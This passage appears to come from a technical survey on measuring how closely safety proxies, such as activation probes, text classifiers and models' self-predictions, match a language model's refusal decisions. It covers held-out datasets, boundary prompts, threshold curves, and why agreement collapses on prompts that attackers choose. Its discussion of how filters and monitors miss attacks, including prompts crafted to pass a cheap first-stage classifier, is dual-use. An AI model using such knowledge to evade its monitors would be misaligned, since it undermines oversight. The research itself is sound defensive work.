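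Even a varied training set can lack a kind of prompt that real users send. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test set also included very long prompts padded with source code, and the harmless ones among these averaged over 900,000 tokens.

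| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weight for each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because a short harmful request has little effect on the average. The window probe avoids this problem, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests. Training on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. A low miss rate isn't enough on its own, since the probe in the last row had one but also flagged most of the harmless long prompts.

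The window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues report wide error bars, and their main tests cover only cyberattacks. They scored the probes against labels of whether a request was an attack, which is suitable for testing a filter, but they didn't compare the probes' outputs with Gemini's refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested their bioweapons classifiers on some unfamiliar prompts. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions altered by methods such as translation or encoding, and some of the alterations were missing from the training data. The earlier result that the best probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size comes from a test set that included these prompts. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than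 a classifier that used 0.6% as much computation as the main model.

Performance on the training distribution poorly predicted these results. Classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large model had much higher errors on the training distribution than fully trained models that did equally well on the test set. A researcher who compared only errors on the training distribution would have wrongly rejected the retrained classifiers.

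Cunningham and colleagues tested a milder change than a new dataset, because the unfamiliar alterations resembled those in training and the harmful prompts all concerned one topic. The red-teamers who supplied some of the other prompts were attacking different models and didn't know about these classifiers. The researchers therefore warn that the probes could do worse against people who target them directly.

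Probes trained on varied data can detect harm in new datasets, though less reliably than in the ones they were trained on. Together, these studies suggest that Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. None of the four studies shows whether a probe matches the target model's refusals on a new dataset.

### Testing whether activations add anything

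A probe's score is no evidence that the activations were useful if a classifier that sees only the prompt's text agrees with the model as often, so such a classifier belongs among the baselines described earlier. It can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attacks on models.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, makes the comparison for a model's own decisions. Kazei asked three small models factual questions and kept those that a model either declined to answer or got wrong. A probe then predicted which of the two would happen, using activations from just before the model began its answer. Four baselines made the same prediction without activations. The first used word counts, and the second used simple features of the text. The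 third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added its expected difficulty. Kazei subtracted the best baseline's accuracy from the probe's.

The probe's advantage was 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3 1.7B, 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama figure was within the normal variation between test runs. Llama declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so the question alone was almost enough to predict its decision, and the activations could add little. On two other sets of questions, the probe's advantage on Llama was 18.4 and 25.4 points, so the small advantage here doesn't show that Llama's activations contain little information about its refusals.

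A safety study could have the same problem. If a model refuses every openly harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, even a perfect probe can't beat a good text classifier by much. All of Qwen's refusals concerned recent events, so Kazei partly avoided this problem by restricting the comparison to questions about recent events. The probe's advantage rose from 7.4 to 9.6 points. A safety study could similarly take only harmful prompts and predict which ones the model refuses.

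The size of the probe's advantage also depends on the baseline. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle predict anything a probe can. Kazei's baselines are simple and, as Kazei acknowledges, probably understate what text alone can predict. The comparison also favors the probe, because Kazei reported the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. Kazei therefore advises against reading much into margins of a couple of points.

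These were refusals due to missing knowledge, so the numbers may not apply to safety refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. A probe trained on knowledge refusals may therefore rely partly on signals that safety refusals lack.

Tsatsos made a similar comparison for harmful prompts, but used harm labels. Harmless and harmful prompts in XSTest share many of the same alarming words, which makes word counts less useful. The probes beat the best text classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On the second test set, drawn mainly from the OR-Bench benchmark, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, so they were probably partly detecting the appearance of harm.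 A probe's advantage over a text classifier on one dataset is weak evidence of a similar advantage on another.

### Choosing which prompts to hold out

A random split is the weakest test, because the training and test prompts share sources, formats and often topics. It may also put near-copies of a prompt in both sets. Kazei's questions, for example, came from 21 template files, and the split didn't keep questions from the same file together. This test can rule out a poor proxy, but a proxy that passes may only have memorised wording.

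Holding out whole sources, as Fomin did, keeps a proxy from benefiting by recognising a particular dataset. This works less well if the held-out datasets were written in a similar way to the remaining ones. A general harm classifier can also pass this test, so the proxy needs to predict the model's decisions better than such a classifier does. Each held-out source should also contain both refused and answered prompts, because otherwise a proxy that always gives the same answer could match the model perfectly.

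A split by topic holds out all prompts on one topic, such as elections, from the proxy's training data. This could reveal whether the proxy has access to the model's own policy. If a developer trained a model to refuse questions about elections, a text classifier trained on the model's decisions about weapons and drugs would have no information about that policy. A probe might still predict the refusals, because its input comes from a model that has learned the policy. If the probe fails, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may handle the new topic through a different internal process.

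One way to control for style is to keep the wording similar and change what the prompt asks for, as in XSTest and in Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a stricter version, with 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests paired by topic and phrasing. A proxy that has memorised trigger words or sentence patterns scores poorly on such pairs, but one could still pass by detecting harmful requests without matching the model's decisions.

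The other way is to keep the request the same and change its wording, including to styles missing from the training data. The harm label then stays the same, but the model's decision may change. For example, o3 answered the dry version of the pyrotechnics question and refused the reworded one. A harm classifier that gives both versions the same label must mispredict the model's decision on one of them. Pairs like this are therefore the most direct test of fidelity among these splits, and many of them will be boundary prompts. The test set should also include pairs on which the model's decision stays the same, because otherwise a proxy could do well just by changing its output whenever the wording changes.

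## Agreement near the decision boundary

Boundary prompts are those on which the target model's own decision is unstable, or flips after a small change in wording or intent. They are usually a small part of a test set, so they barely affect its average. Suppose 5% of prompts lie near the boundary, and a proxy agrees with the model on 99% of the other prompts but does no better than a coin flip on these. Its total agreement is

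$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.9655$$

or about 96.6%. A proxy that was perfect near the boundary would score 99.05%, only 2.5 percentage points more.

The same problem can arise with ten versions of a request, ordered from plainly harmless at level 1 to plainly dangerous at level 10. Suppose the model refuses from level 6 upwards and the proxy predicts refusal from level 5 upwards, so they disagree only at level 5. If the test set contains only the clear cases (levels 1, 2, 9 and 10), agreement is 100%. Agreement would also be 100% for a proxy that predicted refusal from level 3 upwards, or for one that predicted it from level 9 upwards and so missed the refusals at levels 6, 7 and 8.

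*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found a gap like this outside safety. Models answered yes-or-no questions about whether to take an action, and a rule based on an evidence score determined the correct answer. In 19 of 21 models, the share of "yes" answers rose sharply at one unit below the rule's boundary, and no model showed a clear jump at the boundary. A proxy that applied the rule would therefore mispredict most of these models' usual answer at one score and predict it correctly at the others.

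### Models that predict their own refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) measured how agreement changes near the boundary when the proxy is the model's own prediction. Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each. A model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then responded to the same request in a new conversation with no record of the prediction. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals, then grouped the requests by how often the model had refused their different wordings.

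| Accuracy of self-prediction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Refused 80–100% of the time | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

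All four models were worst at predicting their own decisions on requests in the middle two groups. GPT-5.2 had 75 of these unstable requests, the Claude models had 32 to 38 each, and Llama had 18. The models' stated confidence only sometimes indicated whether their predictions were right. Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the highest confidence, but GPT-5.2 also gave the highest confidence on 80% of its errors.

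Llama had the lowest accuracy, even though its predictions separated refused requests from answered ones well. Its d′, which measures this separation, was 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25 and far above GPT-5.2's 2.40. Its criterion was −0.86, which means it predicted refusal much too readily. If the bell-curve assumptions behind d′ hold, moving the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves would raise Llama's accuracy from 80% to about 95%.

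The published figures for Llama aren't fully consistent about how often it wrongly predicted refusal on prompts it answered. The d′ and criterion imply a rate of about 22%, while its accuracy on the requests it almost never refused implies about 31%.

### How much of the drop is the proxy's error

The table shows that self-prediction gets worse near the boundary. Gondil attributes the drop to real uncertainty in the models' decisions rather than to a failure of self-prediction. The published numbers allow a rough check of this explanation.

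Each request has three wordings, so the unstable requests are those on which the model's decisions split two to one. A proxy that gives the same answer for all three wordings of an unstable request is right on at most two of them, or 66.7%. GPT-5.2 had 225 answers to unstable requests, and the published percentages imply that it predicted about 151 of them correctly, or 67.1%. Sonnet 4.5 predicted about 78% correctly.

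| | Stable requests | Unstable requests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 67% | 29 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| Proxy that always outputs the model's majority decision on a request | 100% | 66.7% | 33 points |

The proxy in the last row has perfect information about how the model usually treats each request, but still drops by more than either model did. The split in the models' decisions can therefore explain the whole drop, so the drop alone isn't evidence that the predictions got worse.

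It's harder to say how many of the errors were avoidable. About 74 of GPT-5.2's 100 errors were on unstable requests. If wording fully determines the decision, so that the model always refuses one version of a request and always answers another, a perfect proxy could have avoided all 74.

If the split was pure chance, a proxy could have avoided almost none of them. Suppose the model refuses every wording of a request with the same probability $p$. Among the cases where its three decisions split, a share $p$ have two refusals and the rest have one. A proxy that outputs "refuse" is then right, on average, on

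$$p \times \tfrac{2}{3} + (1-p) \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \frac{1+p}{3}$$

of the answers. This is 50% for $p = 0.5$ and 63% for $p = 0.9$, and it never reaches 66.7% unless the model always refuses, in which case there would be no split. Sonnet 4.5's 78% is above this limit, so some of its splits probably did depend on wording, and its predictions partly followed the wording. That is only about 100 answers, though, so the evidence isn't strong.

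Running each wording many times would show how many of the errors were avoidable. The ceiling derived earlier would then apply to each wording separately, and the proxy's error would be the gap between its score and that ceiling. Gondil collected about one response per wording, so anywhere from almost none to all of GPT-5.2's 74 errors could have been avoidable.

The small number of wordings also undermines two of the study's other results. Gondil found almost no requests with refusal rates between 40% and 60%, and took this as a sign that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. But three wordings can't produce a rate in that range, so the gap comes from the study's design.

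Gondil also reports that GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on the safest group to 0.51 on the next. With three wordings, the safest group contains no refusals, so its hit rate is undefined. A common correction for empty counts sets the hit rate to 50%, which, with the group's false-alarm rate of 3.6%, gives a d′ of about 1.8. The 1.78 probably comes from this correction, which would make the comparison with 0.51 meaningless.

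### Finding boundary prompts

One of Gondil's five levels was meant to contain borderline requests, but only 0.3% of them were refused, compared with 57% at the next level up, "likely harmful". A proxy that always output "comply" would have been right on 99.7% of these borderline requests. Intended severity was an even worse guide in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), where OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of requests with harmful intent at the highest severity level. Researchers therefore have to locate the boundary from the model's behaviour, and each way of doing this favours certain prompts.

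The most direct way to find prompts near the decision boundary is to run every prompt many times and keep those on which the model's decision varies. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 runs gave its most common label. On Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of prompts were unstable, including 89% of the copyright prompts but only 22% of the hacking prompts. A test set of these unstable prompts would therefore mostly measure how well a proxy predicts decisions about copyright.

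Repeated sampling can also select prompts whose answers are merely hard to label. Across Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, 26.8% of prompts changed label at least once, but the share fell to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers on which two judges agreed. Larsen warns that the difference isn't an estimate of judge error, because the filter may also remove real variation. Even so, a boundary set should probably exclude prompts that look unstable in only one judge's labels.

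Another problem arises when researchers use the same runs to select prompts and to score the proxy. A model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time will give a split decision in 27% of sets of three runs. If a researcher keeps the prompt because of that split and scores the proxy on the same three runs, even the best possible proxy will look much worse than it is. Researchers can avoid this by selecting prompts with one batch of runs and scoring the proxy on a new batch.

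Sampling one wording repeatedly still misses prompts on which the decision is stable for that wording but flips when someone rephrases the request. Paraphrase clusters can find these prompts. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from existing tests of unnecessary refusal and generated five variants of each, for example by changing the tone or softening a keyword.

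Anonto and colleagues say a model shows "semantic confusion" when it refuses one phrasing of a request and accepts another with the same intent. To measure it, they take each refused prompt, find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, and calculate a score from differences in the tokens and in the probabilities the model gives them. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75.

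Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of ParaGuard (4.65% and 4.66%), but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. The 0.75 cutoff exaggerates the apparent difference between their boundaries, because it lies just above Mistral's average score of 0.737 and well above Qwen's average of 0.670.

The score is also questionable because it rises as the tokens of the two prompts become less alike. A high score could mean the accepted prompt wasn't a close paraphrase, in which case treating it differently would be less inconsistent. A simpler measure would be the share of clusters in which the model refuses some versions and answers others. A proxy could then be scored on whether it picks out the refused versions in those clusters.

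ParaGuard has other biases. It can reveal only unnecessary refusals, because all its prompts are meant to be harmless. Variants needed a similarity of only 0.60 to the original prompt, which is low enough to allow changes in meaning. Anonto and colleagues also kept only variants that automatic moderation tools gave a mid-range risk score. They generated responses at temperature 0 and identified refusals with a keyword list, which tends to miss indirect refusals.

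Pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in intent cover both sides of the boundary. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,539 pairs of political prompts for testing. One prompt in each pair asks for something like propaganda or targeted manipulation, and the other is a legitimate request on the same subject, so a proxy that only detects politics can't distinguish them.

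The researchers used the pairs to compare two versions of Qwen3 8B that they had trained to refuse political manipulation. Only the second version's training included legitimate prompts from similar pairs.

| | Manipulative prompts refused | Legitimate prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without paired training data | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| With paired training data | 87.7% | 4.2% |

A proxy can become less accurate when the model it was built for is updated. A proxy that matched the first version perfectly would be wrong about the second on at least 29% of the legitimate prompts, because the refusal rate changed by that much. The same update might barely affect agreement on openly harmful requests and everyday questions.

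A language model wrote the prompt pairs, which cover one topic. The two prompts in each pair lie on either side of a policy boundary that López-Ávila and colleagues chose. If the target model answers both prompts, the pair doesn't show where that model would start to refuse.

A researcher with access to a model's activations can also use them to find boundary prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones that still sound suspicious. They then calculated the direction in activation space from harmful prompts to harmless prompts that several models refuse, and kept the rewrites whose shift away from the harmful original followed this direction most closely.

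This selection raised LLaMA2 7B's refusal rate on English prompts from 6.0% in the unselected pool to 61.3% in the final benchmark. For the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%. A proxy that always outputs "comply" would therefore agree with DeepSeek-R1 on about 98% of the benchmark prompts, so a boundary set made for one model can be easy for another. Even LLaMA2's 61.3% refusal rate does not show that the prompts are near its boundary, since the model could always refuse some of them and always answer the rest.

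This method is especially awkward for testing probes. Pan and colleagues assume that a straight line through activation space captures the relevant difference, and a linear probe assumes much the same. Selecting prompts by their position along one direction could make the test unusually hard for a probe that relies on that direction, and would miss boundary prompts that the direction doesn't capture. A set built from the model's decisions alone avoids both problems.

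### Sampling around the boundary

LIME, the local explanation method described earlier, has a similar problem. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME's surrogates matched the model less well near the input than over a wide area. LIME samples from the whole range of the data and gives nearby samples more weight. Features that matter everywhere can therefore hide those that matter only near the input.

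Their alternative first searches outwards from the input until it finds a point on which the model decides differently. It then samples evenly around that point, so that the samples include both decisions, and fits the surrogate to them. They measured local fidelity by AUC in a small region around the original input.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with adjusted weights | Sampling around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
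| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Giving nearby samples even more weight hardly helped, so the gain came from where the samples were. The experiments used small numerical datasets and random forests, so the size of the gain may not carry over to prompts. But the same reasoning applies to a safety proxy trained on openly harmful requests and everyday ones, since hardly any of its training examples show where the model's decision changes.

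Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, find the boundary by bisection. They draw a line from the input to a nearby example with the opposite decision, test the midpoint, keep the half where the decision changes, and repeat. They then sample on both sides of the boundary and fit a linear surrogate.

The researchers also introduced a test of the result. A linear surrogate implies a direction in which the decision should change fastest, so they moved the input in that direction and measured how far it had to go before the model's own decision changed. They compared their method with LIME and with MAPLE, another local explanation method.

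| Dataset and method | Fidelity | Distance to the boundary | Never reached the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia, boundary sampling | 82.0% | 1.03 | 0% |
| Arrhythmia, LIME | 61.1% | 2.92 | 9.9% |
| Arrhythmia, MAPLE | 94.7% | 8.92 | 5.0% |
| Breast cancer, boundary sampling | 81.3% | 2.03 | 0% |
| Breast cancer, LIME | 79.1% | 2.57 | 2.2% |
| Breast cancer, MAPLE | 84.4% | 4.68 | 29.3% |

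MAPLE had the highest fidelity on both datasets but was the worst at showing what would change the decision. The fidelity scores aren't directly comparable, because the boundary method's score is its accuracy on samples near the boundary and the other two are $R^2$ values for probabilities. Vlassopoulos and colleagues say that no single measure of fidelity would suit all the methods, since each samples a different region. The distance test also favours their method, which tunes its sampling to make this distance short. Even so, a surrogate with 94.7% fidelity can describe the nearest boundary poorly.

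A similar test would work for refusals. If a surrogate's rules imply that deleting a phrase will turn a refusal into an answer, a researcher can delete it and run the model again. Bisection could work too, although there is no exact midpoint between two texts. A researcher could use 16 small edits to turn the dry version of the pyrotechnics question, which o3 answered, into the version it refused. Testing the middle version and then halving the remaining range would find an edit that changes the decision in four steps. Each step would need several runs because the model is partly random. The search would also find only one such edit, even if the decision changed back and forth several times.

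### Comparing thresholds and slopes

With a graded series of prompts, a researcher can compare the whole curve of refusal probabilities as well as the labels. Psychologists use such curves to describe how people's yes-or-no answers change with the strength of a stimulus. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes one with four parameters, which for refusals could be written as

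$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\kappa}{1+e^{-(x-\alpha)/\beta}}$$

Here $x$ is the level of the prompt and $\alpha$ is the threshold, the level at the middle of the curve. The scale $\beta$ sets the slope, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the switch sharper. The lapse rates are $\gamma$, how often the model refuses plainly harmless prompts, and $\kappa$, how often it answers plainly dangerous ones.

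Clear cases are useful almost only for estimating the lapse rates. A proxy can match the model on 99% of them because both rarely lapse, even if their thresholds and slopes differ. Estimating a threshold and slope requires prompts near the point where the decision switches. *ALINE* (2025), a method that learns which test points are most informative, also concentrated its tests near the estimated threshold when estimating these two parameters.

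Two curves with the same threshold give the same labels, even if their slopes are very different. Suppose the model and the proxy both have a threshold of 5.5 and no lapses, but the slope is $\beta = 1$ for the model and $\beta = 0.2$ for the proxy.

| Level | Model refuses | Proxy's probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 38% | 8% |
| 6 | 62% | 92% |
| 7 | 82% | 99.9% |

The model and the proxy favor the same decision at every level, so their labels agree completely. But at level 7 the model answers almost one request in five, while the proxy's estimate is about one in 2,000. Anyone who relied on the proxy would greatly underestimate how often dangerous requests get through at that level.

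Agreement also doesn't distinguish a consistent difference in thresholds from one that varies between series. Imagine two proxies tested on many ten-level series. One always switches a level too early, and the other switches a level early on half the series and a level late on the rest. Both agree with the model on 90% of prompts, but raising the threshold would fix only the first. It's therefore worth reporting both the average difference in thresholds and how much it varies between series.

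*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows one way to fit such curves. It models how likely a language model is to decline a question, given the confidence threshold in its instructions, the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The fitted curve gives the point at which declining and answering are equally likely, and how sharply the model switches between them. A safety researcher could fit one curve to the target model's refusals and another to the proxy's outputs on the same prompts, with topic as an extra variable.

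The slope can be impossible to estimate if the switch is very sharp. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), models had to reject cases that broke a known limit by a chosen margin. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every flawed case, down to the smallest margin tested, so the study could only place its threshold below 0.01%. If a model rejects every flawed case above some margin and accepts every one below it, the best-fitting slope is infinite. The same is true of a model that answers everything at level 5 and refuses everything at level 6. The researcher could then say only that the threshold lies between 5 and 6, and any proxy that switches in that range would fit the data equally well.

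Writing a good series of prompts is also difficult. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write three versions of each request, with the same intent but increasing explicitness. Two judges checked the order and the intent, and 242 of the final 647 series needed more than one attempt. The study dropped 67 of the original 714 requests, including 29, mostly about biology, that Claude refused to rewrite. The series therefore under-represent biology, where refusals matter a great deal. Some requests can't form a series because what they ask for is harmful however it is worded. With only three versions per request, the threshold can only be located within a wide range.

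Even a carefully measured threshold holds only for the instructions the model had at the time. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Here d′ measures how well each model's own refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones, not how well a proxy did. Average d′ stayed between about 2.25 and 2.46 across the types of system prompt they compared most closely. The criterion moved more consistently, from 0.55 with prompts that encouraged answering to 0.30 with prompts that encouraged refusal, and in the same direction in all 13 models.

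At a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. There is less evidence for the three most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28 to 30 requests. A proxy that receives only the user's request can't reproduce such a shift, since its input is the same under every system prompt. A probe might, because the system prompt also affects the activations, but a researcher would need to remeasure the probe's threshold under each system prompt to find out.

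## Agreement on inputs chosen to cause errors

Some people write or select prompts to make a model or its proxy decide wrongly. Agreement between the two on these prompts matters to anyone who relies on a proxy for filtering or robustness testing, and high agreement on an ordinary test set does little to guarantee it.

### Why average agreement doesn't carry over

A fidelity score is an average over one distribution of prompts. Suppose the proxy and the model disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution $P$, and let $D$ be the set of prompts on which they disagree. Let $Q$ be another distribution that makes no prompt more than $w$ times as likely as $P$ does. Then

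$$Q(D) = \sum_{x \in D} Q(x) \le w \sum_{x \in D} P(x) = w\varepsilon$$

so disagreement on $Q$ is at most $w\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the limit is 10% at $w = 2$ and 50% at $w = 10$. At $w = 20$ it reaches 100%, which is true of any proxy, so the bound is empty.

Someone who searches for errors can reach this limit. Suppose the proxy and the model disagree on 50 of 1,000 equally likely test prompts. If someone sends only those 50, the weight of each rises 20-fold, from 1/1,000 to 1/50. Agreement falls from 95% to zero, although neither the proxy nor the model has changed.

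A better proxy raises the value of $w$ at which the bound becomes empty, but showing that a proxy is better takes a lot of data. If a proxy never disagrees with the model on 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the bound is empty once $w$ passes about 330.

If the new distribution includes prompts that could never appear in the test distribution, no value of $w$ is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. Fidelity may or may not fall then. Eshbaugh's house-price experiment compared income groups that weren't chosen to cause errors. The linear surrogate's fidelity held steady for the highest incomes, which were missing from the training data, but fell from about 0.65 to 0.289 for the lowest 10%.

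The bound describes the worst case, and a small region of disagreement can be hard to find. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that output zero on all but a tiny share of inputs. With 256 possible values per input feature, even a very small network can be non-zero on fewer than one input in 16 million. A copy that always outputs zero would pass almost any random test, and someone with no inside knowledge might need millions of queries to find the exception. By contrast, if a proxy disagrees with the model on 5% of ordinary prompts, a tester who draws those prompts at random will find a disagreement after 20 tries on average.

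A design can also do well on a fixed test set because nobody is searching for its weak points. Cunningham and colleagues tried a two-stage filter, in which a classifier that uses less compute clears prompts that look safe and a stronger one checks the rest. The filter sometimes did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone, probably because the two classifiers made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this gain may not hold if attackers can easily find prompts that pass the first stage. The same problem applies to a proxy for the model's decisions.

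### What would restore a guarantee

The bound is useful if only the mix of prompts changes. For example, if questions about weapons go from 2% to 6% of traffic and the prompts within each topic stay the same, $w$ is 3 and disagreement can't exceed 15%.

For prompts that someone has altered, a guarantee needs assumptions about how the model and the proxy behave between the prompts that researchers tested. Suppose each gives a probability of refusal and refuses above 0.5. The following assumptions are enough together:

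- Limited changes: the altered prompt is at most a distance $r$ from the original.
- Smoothness: neither probability changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance.
- Margin: on the original prompt, both probabilities are on the same side of 0.5 and at least $m$ away from it.

If $Lr < m$, neither decision can flip, so the proxy and the model still agree. For instance, if each one-word edit changes either probability by at most 0.1 and both start at 0.85, the proxy and the model must still agree after three edits.

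Assuming smoothness is hard to defend for text, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. o3's decision on the pyrotechnics question flipped when the request was blunter. Prompts near the decision boundary also have little margin for such changes in wording.

Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, calculated guarantees of this kind for small image classifiers. They trained "student" networks to imitate a larger "teacher", then asked how far apart the two networks' confidences could get if every pixel changed by up to a set amount. They searched for the worst change to get a lower limit on the largest possible gap, and used the networks' weights to calculate a certified upper limit. They also measured agreement, counting an image only if the networks agreed on the original and the search found no change that made them disagree.

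The table gives their results for handwritten digits, with the average lower and upper limits on the gap.

| Largest change per pixel | Standard student: agreement | Gap in confidence | Student trained on altered images: agreement | Gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 96.3% | 0.04 to 0.07 | 97.3% | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 90.2% | 0.11 to 0.73 | 95.6% | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 68.7% | 0.26 to 0.999 | 91.1% | 0.12 to 0.88 |

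The certified limit is informative for the smallest changes, but for the largest it is close to 1, the maximum possible gap, so it guarantees almost nothing. Even a small certified gap guarantees the same decision only when the teacher's probability is far enough from the decision threshold. For example, with two possible decisions and a gap of at most 0.07, the networks must agree wherever the teacher's probability is below 0.43 or above 0.57, but they could disagree in between.

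Training the student on altered images kept agreement at 91.1% for the largest changes. That figure depends on the search, and a better search could only lower it. Lamb and colleagues found that the number of search steps could change which of two students ranked higher on individual images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, agreement for the student trained on altered images was much lower, falling from 80% to 43% as the allowed change grew.

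Adding altered prompts to a safety proxy's training data might improve its agreement with the model on new prompts, but may reduce its agreement on the training prompts. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports this pattern for image classifiers. Student networks matched their teacher almost perfectly on mildly varied training images and much less well on heavily varied ones. The most heavily varied training set gave the lowest agreement on training images but the highest on test images. Low agreement on a varied training set is therefore not a reason to reject a proxy.

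### Measurements on copied image classifiers

An older experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much agreement can fall even under favourable conditions. They trained a network to recognise types of clothing in the Fashion-MNIST dataset, then trained copies on its answers. The copies all used the same training setup as the original and the same labelled images. They varied only two sources of randomness, the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, and ran each combination ten times.

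They measured agreement on ordinary test images, on test images altered to make the original network err, and on random pixels.

| Randomness shared with the original | Test images | Altered images | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

When the copies shared no randomness with the original network, agreement fell by 26 points on altered images. The copies had the right training setup and data, so excessive simplicity can't explain the drop. Many different networks fit the same ordinary images about equally well, and the training data did little to determine how they behaved on other images. Agreement was also highest on the most typical test images.

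Sharing both kinds of randomness raised agreement by 6.5 points on altered images but by only 0.3 points on test images. A researcher who had only the test scores would therefore have had little reason to prefer the copies that shared both.

The paper describes these figures both as agreement among the ten copies and as fidelity to the original, which are different measures. The figures are also not corrected for chance. Networks often assign random-pixel images to just a few classes, so some of the 60% could be chance agreement.

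Agreement isn't always lower on unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) trained copies using only the labels that the original network returned. With one method of choosing the queries, a copy of a digit classifier agreed with the original on 96.1% of test images and 60.0% of random inputs. For CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement was 24.4% on test images and 65.4% on random inputs. The higher agreement on random inputs is more likely to come from both networks putting most of them in the same class than from the copy having learned the original's treatment of them better than its treatment of photographs. A chance-corrected score would reveal this.

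Moshruba and Parsa also show that the highest possible agreement can be much lower on unfamiliar inputs. Some of their targets were spiking neural networks, which convert each image into random pulses and so can give different answers to the same image. For digits, the highest possible agreement with such a network was 99.7% on test images but 63.6% on random inputs. The copy reached 37.8% agreement on random inputs, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary network. As a share of the highest possible agreement, though, the two results were almost the same (59.5% and 60.0%).

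A language model's decisions could be more random on altered prompts than on ordinary ones. A researcher who measures the ceiling on agreement only on ordinary prompts may mistake the model's randomness for errors in the proxy.

None of these experiments involved refusals, so agreement may drop by a different amount for safety proxies. But the experiments do show that agreement can be above 90% on ordinary inputs and far lower on others.

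### Two directions of measurement

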